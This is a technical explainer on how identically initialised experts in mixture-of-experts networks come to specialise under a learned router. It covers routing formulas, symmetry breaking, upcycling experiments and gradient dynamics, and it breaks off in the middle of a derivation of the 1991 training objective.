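# How identically initialised experts come to specialise under a learned router

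## Experts, routers and the question of how they come to differ

A mixture of experts is a neural network that contains several modules of the same design, called experts, and a small trained component, called the router, which sets how much each expert contributes to the output for a given input. The design dates from around 1990, and many of the largest language models now use it. The experts start out alike and nobody assigns them subjects, but after training they usually respond to different inputs. Researchers have only partly explained how this happens.

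Some vocabulary comes first. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies and adds its way through the weights, and puts out another list. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program computes, for every weight $w$, the slope of the loss $L$ with respect to that weight, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

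$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The procedure is local because each step uses only the slope at the current weights, not information about better weights elsewhere. Training usually begins from small random weights, and a number called the seed determines which weights are drawn.

### How a router divides an input among experts

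Let $x$ be the input vector. In a language model it is the hidden state, the vector that represents one token (a word or piece of a word) inside the network. Suppose there are $N$ experts, $E_1$ to $E_N$. The router is typically a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert, and it gives each expert a score:

$$z = Wx, \qquad z_i = r_i \cdot x$$

where $r_i$ is the row that belongs to expert $i$. The score is high when $x$ points in roughly the same direction as $r_i$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into routing weights, which are positive and sum to one, and the layer's output is the average of the expert outputs under those weights:

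$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i} p_i \, E_i(x)$$

With only two experts the first formula simplifies in a way that matters for everything that follows. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, wrote the routing weight of the first expert as

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)\cdot x}}$$

so the split depends on the difference $r_1 - r_2$ and on nothing else about the router. A large difference gives a sharp boundary, with one expert dominant on each side. A difference of zero gives each expert exactly one half on every input, and the network then has no division at all, only a fixed average. Such a difference, between two experts' router rows or between the weights of the experts themselves, is their contrast.

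The formula for $y$ above describes soft routing, in which every expert runs on every input. Under top-k routing, only the $k$ experts with the highest scores run. The following example uses one input, four experts and invented scores, and each expert outputs a single number to keep the sums easy to follow.

| Expert | Score $z_i$ | Soft routing weight | Top-2 routing weight | Expert output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
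| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | 20 |

Soft routing gives about 6.1 + 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 7.3. Top-2 routing gives about 7.3 + 1.1 = 8.4 with half the computation, because experts 3 and 4 never run (the table includes their outputs only for comparison). If the score of expert 3 rises past 1.0, the soft average changes smoothly, but the top-2 output jumps from 8.4 to 6.8 when expert 3 displaces expert 2.

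The top-2 column follows the order of operations in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026), which keeps only the highest scores and then normalises them. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) applies softmax to all the scores and then keeps only the selected experts, so experts 1 and 2 would retain weights of 0.61 and 0.22 and the output would be about 7.0. The order matters when $k = 1$. If softmax comes after selection, the one remaining expert has a routing weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, so the task loss gives the router no gradient. If softmax is applied to all the experts first, the weight still varies with the score, and the router can learn.

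Under either order, an expert that does not run on an input has no effect on the loss for that input. Its gradient is zero, so the input does not change its weights. Top-k routing therefore determines both which experts process an input and which are trained on it.

### From vowels to language models

The original motive for using separate experts was to reduce interference between subtasks, and had little to do with saving computation. When one network learns several different subtasks, the adjustments that help with one tend to spoil another, which slows learning. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) proposed confining each adjustment to one expert or a few. Hampshire and Waibel had already described such a system for problems whose division into subtasks was known in advance. The 1991 system learned the division, under a training objective that made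 the experts compete for each case. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues called the router a gating network, and much of the literature still uses that name.

Their small test problem used recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, each reduced to two resonant frequencies of the voice. On these two measurements the vowels form two overlapping pairs. Each expert could draw only one straight line through the plane. Different experts came to concentrate on different pairs, although nobody had specified the pairs in advance. A mixture of four experts classified 90% of the test cases correctly, the same as an ordinary network with six hidden units, but trained in an average of 1,124 passes over the data, compared with 2,209 for the ordinary network.

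Jordan and Jacobs then arranged routers in a tree, each dividing the inputs that the one above passed down. They described the result as a "soft" partition of the input space, in which an input near a boundary belongs partly to both sides. Two decades later, in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) stacked several sets of experts, each with its own router. By then the design was attractive because it might allow larger networks that still took little computation to run. Chen and colleagues credit Shazeer and colleagues (2017) with making this practical with a router that selects only a few experts per input, and Fedus and colleagues (2021) with cutting the number to one.

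Current language models are mostly Transformers, which are built from repeated blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Mixture-of-experts models usually replace the feed-forward part with a set of experts and a router. Google's GShard did this with top-2 routing in a translation model of more than 600 billion weights, trained on 2,048 of the company's TPU chips, according to the survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). A model with more weights can store more, but in an ordinary network every weight takes part in processing every token, so computation grows in step with size. Top-k routing lets a model add experts with a smaller increase in computation, because each token passes through only k of them.

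The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. Each of its 61 layers has one shared expert that runs on every token and 384 others, from which the model chooses six per token. There are roughly four trillion ways to choose those six in each layer. *Kimi K3*, another model with openly available weights, has 896 experts and selects 16 per token.

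Real systems differ somewhat from the formulas above. DeepSeek-V4 replaces softmax with a different function for its scores, and in its first three layers a fixed rule assigns experts by token identity, so those layers have no learned choice of expert. In every other layer, training has to produce the assignment. This assignment matters because the experts hold nearly all of the model's weights. The published dimensions imply about 66 million weights per expert in each layer, or about 1.55 trillion expert weights across DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

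### Two meanings of "identical at the start"

Descriptions of these networks often say that the experts begin identical. This can mean two things, and the explanation of how the experts come to differ depends on which one is meant.

In the more common case, the experts have the same architecture and the same distribution of starting weights, but separate random draws. Chen and colleagues, for instance, draw every expert weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small spread, so a given weight might start at 0.013 in one expert and −0.008 in another. No expert has an advantage on average, and no one can predict which inputs each will end up with. The experts still start as slightly different functions, so their contrast is small but not zero.

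In the other case, the experts start as exact copies. This happens when engineers convert an ordinary trained network into a mixture of experts by duplicating its feed-forward part several times, putting a new router in front of the copies and continuing training. When training resumes, the contrast between the experts is zero.

Engineers may initialise the router with small random weights or set it to zero, which Chen and colleagues describe as widespread practice. A router of zeros gives every expert a score of zero on every input, so all experts have the same routing weight. Top-k selection then cannot choose between them, and Chen and colleagues break the tie by adding a small random number to each score. So a network may begin with differences only between the experts, only in how the router scores them, or in neither.

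### The puzzle, and three ways training can end

Chen and colleagues note that in practice all the experts in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model have the same structure, draw their starting weights from the same distribution and go through the same training procedure, while the router starts by spreading the data evenly. They ask, "Why do the experts in MoE diversify instead of collapsing into a single model?" They also ask how the router learns to send each input to the right expert.

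Training may not find a division of labour even when one would lower the loss, because gradient descent follows the local slope, which may not lead there. Chen and colleagues give a case in which very simple experts could in principle solve a problem perfectly but fail to learn it. The experts and the router also depend on each other. While the experts all compute the same function, no way of sorting the inputs is better than any other, so the router has nothing to learn. Until the router sorts the inputs, all the experts train on the same mixture of data, so they have little tendency to diverge. Specialisation therefore cannot begin until either the experts differ or the router starts sorting the inputs.

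Training does not always produce a division of labour. Distinguishing the possible results requires measuring both how much input each expert receives and whether the experts compute different things. Ahrac and colleagues measure the first with $f_i$, the fraction of all assignments in a batch of training examples that go to expert $i$. The fractions sum to one, so perfectly even use means $f_i = 1/N$ for each of the $N$ experts. The second requires comparing the expert functions $E_i(x)$, for example by running two experts on the same inputs.

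Specialisation, as used here, requires the experts to compute different functions and the router to send them different kinds of input. Experts that differ but receive inputs at random do not divide the labour.

In routing collapse, a few experts receive nearly all the inputs and the others stop learning. With four experts, the shares of the inputs might be 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Ahrac and colleagues report that this usually happens without intervention. To prevent it, most training recipes include some form of load balancing, a rule that pushes the router towards using the experts evenly.

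Redundancy is harder to notice because a chart of expert use would look healthy. The experts receive similar shares of the input, say 0.25 each, but compute much the same function, so the four together are equivalent to one. The vocabulary adds to the confusion, because the "collapsing into a single model" in Chen and colleagues' question refers to redundancy, not uneven use. Redundancy can also be partial. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* criticises designs with a small number of large experts, such as Mixtral, which has eight per layer, because their experts tend to learn the same common abilities.

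A single network can show more than one of these results at once. In the vowel experiment, some experts divided the vowel pairs between them, as Jacobs and colleagues had hoped. In every simulation, with four experts or eight, all but two or three experts ended with routing weights of effectively zero on every input. Accuracy did not suffer, because two or three straight lines were enough to separate the vowels.

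## Why exact copies stay identical, and what first sets them apart

Expert numbers are only labels. If experts 1 and 2 swap places and their router rows move with them, the sum $y = \sum_i p_i E_i(x)$ has the same terms in a different order, so the output does not change. This property is called exchange symmetry. $N$ experts can be listed in $N! = N \times (N-1) \times \dots \times 1$ orders. As long as no two experts match in both their weights and their router rows, each order is a different setting of the network with exactly the same loss. Any isolated minimum of the loss therefore comes with at least $N!$ equivalent copies, as Rastegar notes in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). Eight experts give 40,320 copies, and the 384 selectable experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro give a number with 828 digits.

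Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, proved that under soft routing the router has almost no other freedom of this kind. If two mixtures compute the same function, and within each mixture the experts are all different and so are the differences between router rows, then the mixtures can differ only in the order of their experts and in a constant added to every router row. The constant has no effect because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Relabelling the experts is also harmless under top-k routing, except on inputs where scores tie, when the output depends on the tie-breaking rule.

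Relabelling the experts doesn't change the loss, so nothing in the task favours expert 3 over expert 5 as the one for computer code. Which expert takes that role depends on the starting weights and on chance events during training. If two experts have equal weights and equal router rows, there is no difference between them for training to act on.

### Equal weights and equal routing give equal updates

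Take soft routing, and let $\theta_i$ stand for all the weights of expert $i$. For one input $x$, let $g = \partial L / \partial y$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and let $J_i(x)$ hold the slopes of expert $i$'s output with respect to its weights. The chain rule gives the two gradients that matter:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i \, J_i(x)^{\top} g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = p_i \,\big[\, g \cdot (E_i(x) - y)\,\big]\, x$$

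The left-hand formula scales an expert's update by its routing weight. The right-hand formula raises an expert's score on $x$ when moving the combined output towards that expert's output would lower the loss.

Now suppose that at some step $\theta_1 = \theta_2$ and $r_1 = r_2$.

1. The scores $r_1 \cdot x$ and $r_2 \cdot x$ are equal on every input, so $p_1 = p_2$.
2. The two experts compute the same function, so $E_1(x) = E_2(x)$ and $J_1(x) = J_2(x)$.
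3. The slope $g$ belongs to the layer's output and is common to both.
4. Every factor in the two formulas is therefore equal, and so are the gradients.
5. Equal weights minus equal steps leave equal weights, so the same argument applies at the next step and at every step after it.

Identical experts can separate only if something acts on one and not the other. Drawing the training examples at random does not separate them, because both experts see the same examples. An optimiser such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, does not separate them either, provided those averages also start equal.

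If all $N$ experts and router rows are equal, then $E_i(x) = y$ for every expert, so the square bracket is zero and the router does not change. Each expert receives $1/N$ of the gradient that a single network would receive, so the mixture remains $N$ copies of one ordinary network.

The proof depends on both equalities, and a small example shows what happens when one fails. Each of two experts outputs a single number that does not depend on the input. Input A ($x = 1$) has target +1 and input B ($x = -1$) has target −1. The loss is half the squared error, summed over both inputs, and the learning rate is 0.1.

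| Starting difference | Outputs of experts 1 and 2 | Routing weight of expert 1 on A and B | Change after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | None |
| Router rows only | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 | Outputs become 0.02 and −0.02 |
| Experts only | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | $r_1 - r_2$ rises from 0 to 0.02 |

In the second row the experts start as exact copies, but expert 1 receives 0.6 of the upward push from A and 0.4 of the downward push from B, so it ends the step slightly above zero and expert 2 ends slightly below. The router does not change on that step, because the experts were still equal when the program computed the router's gradient, but it will change on the next. In the third row the experts differ first, and the router then starts to favour expert 1 on A.

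The gradients of copied experts are strictly identical at the start only if the router treats the copies equally, a condition that descriptions of these networks sometimes omit. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models, attributes the weak specialisation of copied experts to the lack of any initial variation between their gradients, without mentioning the router. Its own recipe meets the condition because the router starts with all zeros, so its designers had to make the experts themselves differ.

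A recipe in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's training software, comes closer to the symmetric state without reaching it. It cuts a trained feed-forward network into two halves, duplicates each half to make four experts, and also duplicates the router rows. Top-2 selection then always picks one copy of each half, which reproduces the original network's output. For this to work, experts that share a router row must hold different halves, and the two copies of the same half must have different rows. No two experts therefore have both the same weights and the same router row, so all four can separate.

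### Where the first difference comes from

When the experts' initial weights are drawn separately at random, the small differences between them make the router's gradient nonzero. In the theoretical model of Chen and colleagues, each expert's initial weights align slightly better with one cluster of inputs, and the weights then grow in that direction.

Random router rows have the effect shown in the second row of the table. They also give the difference between experts some structure. The score is a linear function of the hidden state, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores, and each expert gets extra weight on a whole region of inputs. The division is arbitrary at first but consistent from one step to the next.

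The training program adds newly drawn noise to the scores for each token and each expert, so on any one step two exact copies receive slightly different routing weights and slightly different updates. Over many steps the copies drift apart, but the noise doesn't give either of them a particular kind of input to handle, because it contains no information about the input.

A rule for breaking ties can also separate experts, though not always usefully. For mathematical convenience, both Tran and colleagues and Rastegar break ties in favour of the lower-numbered expert. In a top-2 network with a router of zeros, this rule would send every token to experts 1 and 2. If those two were exact copies, they would receive the same data with equal routing weights and so stay identical. The rule would separate the used experts from the unused ones without dividing the inputs. Breaking ties at random instead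 gives each expert its own random sample of tokens.

Top-k selection can choose between two experts only if their scores differ or a rule breaks the tie, but it can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in training. If the experts' scores for a token differ by 0.001, soft routing gives them weights of 0.50025 and 0.49975, so they train on nearly the same mixture of data. Top-1 routing trains only one of them on that token. A router whose rows differ very little can therefore give two experts entirely different training sets.

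### What width does to the initial differences

In a network trained from scratch, separate random draws give the experts different starting weights, but a theoretical result suggests that these differences may matter little when the experts are very large. *Why Routers Freeze*, by Dhir, Cevher and Vankadara, studies what happens as the width of the network grows towards infinity while the number of experts stays fixed.

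The reason width matters is the ordinary arithmetic of averages. An expert contains a layer of hidden neurons, and under the scaling relevant here its output behaves like an average over them:

$$E(x) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j \, \phi(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $m$ is the number of neurons, $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron $j$, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. The neurons start as independent draws from one distribution. If their contributions vary by about 1, the averages of two separately drawn experts typically differ by about $\sqrt{2/m}$. That is 0.14 with 100 neurons, 0.014 with 10,000 and 0.0014 with a million. Any particular neuron in expert 1 still differs from its counterpart in expert 2, but the two experts contain the same population of neurons and so compute nearly the same function. In the limit, experts with separate draws behave like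 exact copies.

Whether the router can keep learning depends on how the starting weights and learning rates change with width. With standard settings, Dhir and colleagues find that the router's scores diverge after a single step that changes the network's internal features. Softmax then gives nearly all the weight to one expert. Its slope there is almost zero, so the router's gradients vanish, which is the freezing in the paper's title. They therefore derive a version of μP (maximal update parametrisation), which aims to keep the change in every part of the network moderate at any width.

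This restores stability, but soft routing then produces the same router dynamics for every expert, so the experts remain identically distributed and do not specialise. With a softmax router, the symmetry also removes the router's gradient, because the bracket in the formula above is zero when every $E_i(x)$ equals $y$.

Top-k routing behaves differently in the same limit. The scores of different experts approach a common value, but top-k selects experts only by the rank of their scores, so a gap of 0.0014 has the same effect on selection as a gap of 1. The small fluctuations that remain at any finite width therefore decide which expert receives each token, and the experts begin to train on different data. Dhir and colleagues call top-k an implicit symmetry-breaking mechanism.

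Other analyses support the averaging argument, though they do not all take the same limit. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) find averaging at two levels, with the network's hidden state averaging over expert outputs and each expert output averaging over neurons. They let the number of experts grow along with everything else, while *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) keeps it fixed, as Dhir and colleagues do. The choice of scaling is also disputed. In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Vankadara, Haas and colleagues report that μP does not reliably make larger models better, and they propose a scaling with qualitatively different limiting behaviour. The failure of soft routing is therefore a result for one way of scaling a network and may not hold for others.

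Soft routing can still work at ordinary sizes. It worked for the vowel experts of 1991, where each expert was a single line and had no large population of neurons to average away its starting position. At any finite width, some difference between the experts remains, and the outcome depends on whether training enlarges it.

### Random routers need varied inputs

A random router can give the experts different data only if the hidden states it receives differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, studied routing at random initialisation, before load balancing has had any effect. A random linear router scores tokens differently when their hidden states vary, so top-k selection spreads them across the experts, but if the hidden states are nearly alike, it selects the same few experts for almost every token.

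To see why, split each hidden state into a part $c$ that all tokens share and a part $d$ that is specific to the token. The score of expert $i$ is then

$$r_i \cdot x = r_i \cdot c + r_i \cdot d$$

The term $r_i \cdot c$ is the same for every token, so it gives the experts a fixed ranking. If $c$ is ten times as long as $d$, the shared term varies about ten times as much between experts as the token-specific term does, and the ranking rarely changes. Most experts then receive almost no tokens, even though the router's rows are as random as before. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), a related paper by the same group, uses the similarity of hidden states to explain expert use also in trained models.

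Hidden states tend to become alike in deep Transformers that use the common pre-norm design. Wang and colleagues argue that multiplying each block's contribution by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, counteracts this and so spreads tokens more evenly across experts at the start of training. They also observe that Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises each matrix update, better preserves this balance during training.

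That second claim may not hold in every layer. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) cites a comparison at about 60 billion parameters, with only one run per setting, in which the first mixture-of-experts layer was less balanced early in training under Muon than under AdamW, a variant of Adam. It also notes that hidden states in the lowest 20 of 26 layers are more alike in Moonlight, a model trained with Muon, than in a very similar model trained without it. But the two models differ in training data and load balancing too, so the optimiser may not be the cause.

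### Upcycling, where the experts really are copies

Training from scratch automatically produces experts that differ. Upcycling instead builds the experts by copying the feed-forward part of an ordinary ("dense") trained network, so they start out already trained but identical.

In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) replaced half of the feed-forward layers in language and vision models with sets of 32 exact copies. They drew the router's weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 and continued training. In most of the models, each expert selected its highest-scoring tokens (Expert Choice), while the language models' decoders used top-2 routing. This setup is a large-scale example of the second row of the table above, with equal experts and unequal router rows. Consistent with the proof, they explain that the copies diverge once the router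 sends them different tokens.

Upcycling saved computation. After extra training that used about 60% as much computation as the original training, the smallest upcycled language model averaged 79.2 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The original network scored 77.1 with a similar amount of extra training, and a mixture trained from scratch with the same extra computation scored 74.5. The from-scratch mixture needed about 120% of the original budget to catch up on the pretraining task. Komatsuzaki and colleagues attribute that mixture's faster progress per step partly to a larger learning rate and partly to experts that could diversify from the beginning. They also tried adding random noise to the copies to encourage diversity, but small amounts made little difference and large amounts did harm.

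Longer training showed the disadvantage of starting from copies. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) built mixtures of eight experts with top-2 routing from dense networks of 152 million and 1.5 billion weights, and trained them on 500 billion tokens. Their method copies the feed-forward part into every expert, then redraws the weights of a random half of the hidden neurons in each copy from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the weights being replaced. Since each expert loses a different half, any two share only about a quarter of the original neurons. The scores below are averages over 12 Japanese and English tasks.

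| Starting point of the experts | From the 152M network | From the 1.5B network |
|---|---|---|
| Random, whole model trained from scratch | 16.6 | 34.5 |
| Exact copies | 17.9 | 37.4 |
| Copies with noise added to half the weights | 18.6 | 39.1 |
| Copies with half the neurons redrawn | 19.7 | 40.3 |
| All expert neurons redrawn, other layers copied | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The experts in the last row inherited no trained weights, yet they finished ahead of the exact copies at both sizes. Over this length of training, losing the inherited knowledge did less damage than starting with identical experts. Noise also helped here, contrary to the earlier finding, but the experiments differ in the number of experts, the routing method and the length of training, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

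In Nakamura and colleagues' larger model, with load balancing applied to all layers jointly, the router always selected two of the exact copies and made little or no use of most of the others. Balancing each layer separately removed that pattern, but the copies then received nearly uniform shares of Japanese, English and code in every layer except the last, much as in Mixtral. The partly redrawn experts and those trained from scratch visibly specialised in particular kinds of text under both forms of balancing.

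The exact copies always had a randomly initialised router, so the proof did not imply that they would stay identical. They apparently did separate, but too slowly or too weakly to produce a clear division. Changing the router's starting weights did not help. Five different distributions gave average scores between 30.8 and 32.3 after 50 billion tokens, and Nakamura and colleagues concluded that the choice is probably not critical as long as it avoids extremes. The *OLMoE* team (2024) compared upcycling with training from scratch for its open model and chose the latter. They suggest that a well-trained dense network may already be so close to a good solution that its copies have little room to explore.

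More recent designs create the differences in other ways. *Mamoda2.5* (2026), a model for images and text, has 128 small experts, each made from its own random sample of 1,024 of the original network's 14,336 neurons. Each neuron appears in about nine experts on average, but no two experts have the same set, so they differ without added noise. However, *DivMoE* (2026) reports that Drop-Upcycling, which redraws some neurons, collapses in a version with many small experts.

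Differences between copies can also hurt performance when training data are scarce. *SPRI* (2026) compared exact, noisy and partly redrawn copies in that setting. All of them did worse than continuing to train the dense network, and their outputs had moved further from the dense network's. SPRI's design runs one intact copy of the original feed-forward part on every token and gives the selectable experts small corrections built from separate components of that part's weight matrix.

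## How the router and the experts enlarge a small difference

An expert that handles slightly more of one kind of input becomes slightly better at it, and the router then sends it more of that kind. This loop follows from the gradient formulas for soft routing, without any special rule. The formulas are easiest to read when the loss is a squared error.

### Two updates that reinforce each other

Let $d$ be the correct output for an input $x$. The layer's output $y$ is a blend of the expert outputs, and $e = d - y$ is the error that remains. The loss is half the squared error:

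$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - y \rVert^2, \qquad y = \sum_i p_i E_i$$

An expert's output enters the blend multiplied by its routing weight, so moving $E_i$ a little moves $y$ by $p_i$ times as much. A gradient step therefore pushes the expert's output by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_i} = p_i \, e$$

On any one input, every expert receives a push in the same direction, and the routing weight sets its size.

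For the router, the sum-to-one property of softmax matters. Raising the score $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other weight $p_j$ at the rate $p_i p_j$. The effect on the blend is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)E_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j E_j = p_i\,(E_i - y)$$

and so the push on the score is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i \; e \cdot (E_i - y)$$

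*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) starts from the same pair of updates and studies how routing weights become concentrated and how they recover.

The router's update is positive when the expert's output lies on the target's side of the blend. It is tempting to read this as "the router favours the more accurate expert", and for small differences that is right. Expanding the squares gives the exact condition:

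$$e \cdot (E_i - y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert d-y\rVert^2 - \lVert d-E_i\rVert^2 + \lVert E_i-y\rVert^2\Big)$$

An expert with a smaller error than the blend always gains. The last term can also make an expert with a larger error gain, if its output is far from the blend in the direction of the target. Suppose the target is 1 and the blend is 0.5. An expert that outputs 0.9 gets a push proportional to 0.2, and one that outputs 5 gets a push proportional to 2.25. The second expert's answer is much worse, but mixing in a little of it brings the blend closer to 1. This effect is small at the start of training and large at the end.

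Suppose that expert 1 has a slightly larger routing weight on computer code than on prose. Its average update over the whole data set then favours code, and its output on code moves a little closer to the target than the blended output does. The router's update then raises the expert's score on code, so at the next step its routing weight on code is larger and its own update favours code more strongly. The loop can also start with an expert whose random starting weights happen to suit code.

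### Two inputs and two experts

The earlier example, with inputs $+1$ and $-1$ and targets equal to the inputs, shows the whole process. Let expert 1 output $c$ and expert 2 output $-c$, and average the loss over the two inputs. The router now has a single trainable number $u$ and gives expert 1 the weight $1/(1+e^{-ux})$, so the symmetric state is $c = u = 0$. Time here is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so one unit is 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

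Near the symmetric state, expert 1 has a weight of about $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{u}{4}$ on the input $+1$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{u}{4}$ on $-1$. The errors are close to $+1$ and $-1$, and the average push is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac12+\tfrac{u}{4}\big)(+1) + \big(\tfrac12-\tfrac{u}{4}\big)(-1)\Big] = \frac{u}{4}$$

Expert 2 receives the opposite push, so the two outputs remain mirror images. The blend is $c\tanh(ux/2)$, or about $cux/2$ when both numbers are small. Raising $u$ moves it towards the target at the rate $c/2$ on either input, which gives

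$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{c}{2}$$

Each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. Combining the two equations gives $d^2c/dt^2 = c/8$, so the contrast grows exponentially at the rate $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.354$ and doubles about every two time units.

Because growth is exponential, the time the contrast needs to reach order one depends only weakly on the size of the starting difference. With $u = 0$, it takes about 15 time units when $c = 0.01$ and about 28 when $c = 0.0001$. The loss hardly moves during most of that time.

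The sign of $c + 0.707u$ at the start determines which expert ends up with which input, because this combination grows at the rate 0.354 while $c - 0.707u$ shrinks at the same rate. Suppose $c = 0.01$ and $u = -0.02$. Expert 1 starts with the better answer for $+1$, but the router leans towards using it for $-1$. The sum is about $-0.004$, so expert 1 ends up with $-1$. The pair falls back to the symmetric state only if the sum is exactly zero. That cannot happen by chance in this example, though other tasks and training rules can make small differences die out.

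Rastegar calculated the router's half of this loop for inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. If two experts already differ slightly, a balanced router is unstable and moves towards the boundary between the two subtasks. The calculation leaves out how the experts respond, and Rastegar presents it as an illustration, not a theorem about joint training.

### Why the two experts end up sharing the work

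Once $c$ and $u$ are no longer small, the full equations are needed. Let $R = 1 - c\tanh(u/2)$ be the error that remains on the input $+1$. Then

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \tfrac12 R \tanh\frac{u}{2}, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \frac{R\,c}{2\cosh^2(u/2)}$$

Starting from $c = 0.01$ and $u = 0$, they give the following course.

| Time | $c$ | $u$ | Weight of expert 1 on input +1 | Blend on input +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
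| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.74 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Limit | 1.41 | 1.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The network ends with zero loss, but neither expert is a pure specialist that gives the correct answer alone. Where the answer is 1, expert 1 outputs 1.414 with a weight of about 85% and expert 2 outputs −1.414 with a weight of about 15%, so the two combine to give the right answer: $0.854 \times 1.414 - 0.146 \times 1.414 = 1$.

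The endpoint can be calculated exactly. Dividing one equation by the other removes both $R$ and time, and shows that $c^2 - \cosh u$ stays constant throughout training. For a vanishingly small start, this constant is −1. Combining this with the condition for zero loss, $c\tanh(u/2) = 1$, gives $c = \sqrt{2}$ and a routing weight of $(1 + 1/\sqrt2)/2 \approx 0.854$.

Many other pairs satisfy the zero-loss condition. Experts at ±2 with weights of 75% and 25% solve the task, and so do experts at ±1.01 with weights of 99.5% and 0.5%. Training stops at the first such pair it reaches, because $R$ multiplies both updates, and both are zero when the blend is right.

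The relative learning rates of the router and the experts therefore affect how the experts divide the work. If the experts learn at a tenth of the router's rate, the same calculation ends at ±1.08 with weights of about 96% and 4%, because the router strongly favours one expert before the experts have grown enough to make the blend correct.

Xu and colleagues proved related results for a layer with a single target and expert outputs that training can move freely. If the experts never change, the routed output can approach the blend of expert outputs nearest the target. When that blend is a single expert's output, routing becomes all-or-nothing. In the example above, with the experts held at ±0.5, no blend reaches the target of 1, so the router keeps shifting weight towards the nearer expert. But if the experts learn at any fixed positive rate, the error decays fast enough that the router scores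 settle at finite values and every expert keeps some weight. If the experts learn slowly, routing can look all-or-nothing for a long time before the scores settle.

### The 1991 objective and its pure specialists

Jacobs and colleagues had already objected to training experts on the error of their blended output. Each expert then has to cancel the error the others leave, so when one changes, the targets of all the others change too. They argued that this coupling leads to solutions that use many experts for each case.

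Hinton's *Lecture 15*, notes for an introductory course, illustrates the objection with a picture in which training moves a predictor away from the right answer. Suppose two equally weighted experts output 0.9 and 1.5 when the target is 1. Their blend is 1.2, which is too high, so the update lowers both outputs and moves the first expert further from the target.

A simple remedy is to compare each expert with the target separately. If the router picks one expert at random, with probability $p_i$, the expected squared error is $\sum_i p_i \lVert d - E_i \rVert^2$. Each expert must now produce the whole answer, and the router raises the score of any expert whose error is below the weighted average. Jacobs and colleagues found that this works, but they obtained better results with a different objective:

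$$L = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac12 \lVert d - E_i\rVert^2}$$

If the router picks an expert and that expert's answer is normally distributed around $E_i$ with variance one, then $L$ is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the probability that the answer is correct.

To find the updates, write $a_i = e^{-\frac12 \lVert d - E_i\rVert^2}$ for how well expert $i$ fits the answer, and substitute the softmax formula for $p_i$:

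$$L = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j} a_j + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_i$ gives one simple term from each logarithm:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = h_i - p_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{p_i a_i}{\sum_j p_j a_j}$$

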